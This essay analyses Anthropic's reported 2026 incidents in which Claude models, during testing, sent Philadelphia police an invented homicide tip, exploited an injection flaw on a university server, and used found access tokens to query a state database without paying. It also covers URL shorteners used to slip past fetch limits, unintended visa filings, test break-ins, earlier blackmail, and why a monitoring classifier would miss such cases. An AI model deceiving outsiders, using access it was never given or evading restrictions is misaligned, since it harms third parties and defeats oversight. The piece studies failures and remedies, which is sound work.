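An AI agent can send false information to people who never asked it anything. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website with a made-up tip, suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

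### What the models did

Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Anthropic sorts the cases into four kinds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) retells the main examples.

In the most technical case, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server. It needed a tool that the university hosted for a scientific analysis, but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any requested file, and used the script to copy the script's own code. The code had an injection flaw, which the model used to run the commands.

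In another case, Claude Mythos 5 looked through the settings file of a local government's property map, found valid access tokens (strings that software uses as passwords), and used them to query the map's underlying server directly. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Models also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them.

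The tip belongs to the remaining kind, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports another example, in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after practice environments failed to load.

According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic found the new cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The company presents them as examples and refers to the cases it has identified "to date", so there are four kinds of incident but more than four incidents. The visa forms alone account for 20 submissions.

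Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. That seems a fair description of what happened, but the false tip did little harm partly because the police website marked it as spam, which Anthropic had no control over.

### An invented witness

Anthropic had given Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the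 form.

Whether the model broke its instructions depends on what "destructive" means. A false tip deletes nothing, but it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. If the word covers such harm, the model disobeyed; otherwise, whoever wrote the instructions left a gap. The finance study's Rule M would probably have assigned this failure to the author of the instructions, because a reader can easily name the missing instruction.

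Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That describes the university server and the unpaid database query well, but not the tip, where nothing blocked the model. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's separate explanation of the tip, that Claude seemed to have "only been producing example content for the task". If that is right, the model failed to distinguish an example from a real submission, and training it to stop at obstacles would not necessarily help.

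The police objected to the tip and also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department's full complaint, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, was about the delay in "detecting and reporting" it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, if it told them on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports. (Anthropic gives 8 October.) A rule requiring disclosure within a day of discovery would have removed only about a tenth of the delay, so most of the remedy has to be better monitoring.

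### Four failures and four repairs

The table gives an interpretation of how the incident divides among the remedy layers. The changes come from Anthropic's report, Bot Mutiny's summary of it, and the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| Failure | Remedy layer | What Anthropic changed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sent an invented sighting; in other cases, models worked around restrictions | Weights | It is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely | Whether the training carries over to new situations |
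| The instructions and tools allowed form submissions | Scaffold | It built tooling that blocked all the described cases when tested on them | Whether the tooling stops actions unlike those cases |
| The test ran on live websites | Deployment architecture | It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations, and is moving internal agents to contained infrastructure | When access returns, and what agents may do outside evaluations |
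| Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days | Institutions | It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and is publishing reports more often | How fast it will find the next case, and who will check |

A change in any one of the first three rows might have prevented the tip. The fourth is a different failure, because faster detection could not have stopped the first false tip. It could have stopped a second, though, and it would have let the police correct their records much sooner.

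Turning off internet access is the most certain fix, since a model can't submit a form to a site it can't reach, but it is also the most limited. The suspension covers only evaluations, and the unpaid database query happened during a researcher's project, so the move to contained infrastructure matters too. Customers' agents will also keep using the live web. If Anthropic tests only offline, it may learn from customers about some kinds of misbehaviour that it would otherwise have found itself.

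Copies of real websites would be a reasonable compromise, because a form submitted on a copy doesn't reach the real site. But if a copy doesn't load and the agent still has an internet connection, it may use the original, as the visa applications show. The network therefore has to block access to real sites, so that the test ends if a copy breaks.

The new tooling blocked every described case, but this is less impressive because Anthropic already knew those cases. Bot Mutiny reports that live access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." The difficulty is deciding which behaviors count as "like these." In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's response to the earlier break-ins, including a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.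 Anthropic designed it to detect a model that aggressively probes or escapes a test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. Haiku 4.5 did none of these things, because its testers had sent it to the web on purpose, so the classifier would probably have let the tip through.

A search for past incidents has the same weakness, because what it finds depends on the class of failure the investigator looks for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, many from evaluations outside cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September the company reported four break-ins and no other cases of similar or worse severity. It found the false tip 19 days later, which is consistent with the earlier report because a made-up tip is less severe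 than a break-in.

### Three ways onto the internet

The earlier incidents help separate the model's contribution from the test's. All four break-ins occurred in exercises built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic first explained the incidents as a misunderstanding with the partner.

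That account suggests a fix outside the model, and Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed. But it also identified two problems with the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a supporting experiment, researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran Claude Mythos 5 from that point. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. So correcting the false statement in the instructions would not have been enough in that case. Anthropic also reports that models tried to stop the task in some of the incidents, and it thinks such harmful actions are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

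The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Nothing was misconfigured; AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It had the same access in the other 34 runs but took no such actions, so internet access made the harm possible but not inevitable. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

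An observer would describe all of these cases as a model acting on real systems during a test. But the model's connection to those systems came from a partner's mistake in the break-ins, AISI's policy in the hacking exercise, and Anthropic's choice of task in the case of the tip, so a different party has to make the fix in each case.

### Would a fix in the weights last?

Of the four repairs, only training would go with the model to every customer. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, is not enough on its own, at least in the short term. Research by its staff helps explain why.

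In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented with training older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved its scores on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

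This suggests that Anthropic shouldn't expect much from training on examples of police forms and visa applications. A model could learn to avoid those and still make up a complaint to a restaurant inspector. Training on why it is wrong to deceive outsiders, or to take data that someone charges for, is more likely to cover cases nobody has listed.

Success on a test of one kind of misbehaviour is also weak evidence about another. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and says newer models no longer do it. Haiku 4.5 was one of the models with a perfect score on the blackmail test. A buyer could not have predicted the false tip from that score, though the tip doesn't prove that the training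 failed to generalise, because carelessness with a form is quite unlike blackmail. In a later post, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and presents case studies of other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, judged more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. As an insider he has little reason to exaggerate this, but a statement of research priorities is not a measurement. However, the improvement in OpenAI's tests of authorised scope shows that changes in training can greatly affect behaviour very close to persistence, although it doesn't show how far the effect extends beyond the tests.

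Anthropic could use its own cases to test whether training teaches a model something more general than a list of forbidden actions. It could train a model on examples of three of the four kinds of action, then test it on copies of the websites from the fourth. If misbehaviour fell there too, the training would have generalised. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, since later training can weaken the effects of earlier training. A blocked network connection also needs maintenance, but its effect doesn't depend on which model is running.

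### Who has to answer to outsiders

Governments have begun to treat responding to these incidents as a duty of institutions. Cross reports that the White House's AI task force, created on 4 October, responded by telling companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional." Nine days of technical review before telling the police would be hard to reconcile with "immediately". But the instruction applies only after a company notices the behaviour, so it doesn't address the 72 days before this incident was noticed.

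According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

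The Next Web also reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, so the argument is strongest for unreleased models and weaker for one like Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale when it sent the tip. Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A break-in at a real company seems to qualify as such testing, but the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a company could reply that it never intended the exercise to leave the simulation.

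Research exemptions exist because laboratory experiments don't expose the public to the product. That reason no longer applies once a test reaches somebody else's server, whatever the courts decide about the wording. If an exemption still protected the company, its victims would also have to depend on voluntary disclosure.

Voluntary disclosure has produced a lot of information about these incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for credible third-party verification. The way the fourth break-in was found supports his point. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company noticed the missing set, which contained the fourth break-in, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

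### What one label hides, and what four owners can lose

Under OWASP's scheme, the false tip would most naturally count as Excessive Agency, the entry for agents that can do more than they should. That label suggests a useful fix, either removing the agent's ability to submit forms or requiring a person to approve each submission. But it leaves out the ambiguous instruction, the invented sighting and the ten weeks in which nobody looked. It also fits the token cases badly. Nobody gave Mythos 5 permission to query the state agency's database. It used a token it had found, so reviewing the permissions Anthropic had granted might not have revealed a problem.

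The label "misalignment" would have the opposite fault, because it directs attention to the model's weights and away from the decision to let a model perform made-up tasks on random live websites. That decision was risky however well Anthropic had trained the model.

Dividing the incident among four owners avoids both mistakes but creates another risk. The training team can reduce misbehaviour, the evaluation team can rewrite the task, the infrastructure team can close the connection, and the policy team can tell everyone affected, all without anyone checking whether the repairs work together. Each team might also do less because it expects the others to catch what it misses. The problem would be worse if the teams belonged to different companies. In the break-ins, the partner controlled the faulty environment and Anthropic controlled the model, and a misunderstanding between them left the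 connection open.

The Philadelphia police dealt with one company and demanded that technology companies take "all appropriate steps" to keep false information from reaching law enforcement. They had no reason to care which team wrote the instructions. An incident record should therefore name one person or body responsible for the whole incident, as well as an owner for each fix. Anthropic has done something similar internally. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the break-ins, the company paused some training and reassigned teams to security work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous role.

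The person accountable for the tip incident could start by rerunning the original task on an isolated copy of the police website, first with every repair in place and then with each repair removed in turn. If only the network block prevents the submission, Anthropic will know it is relying on that block before it restores internet access.
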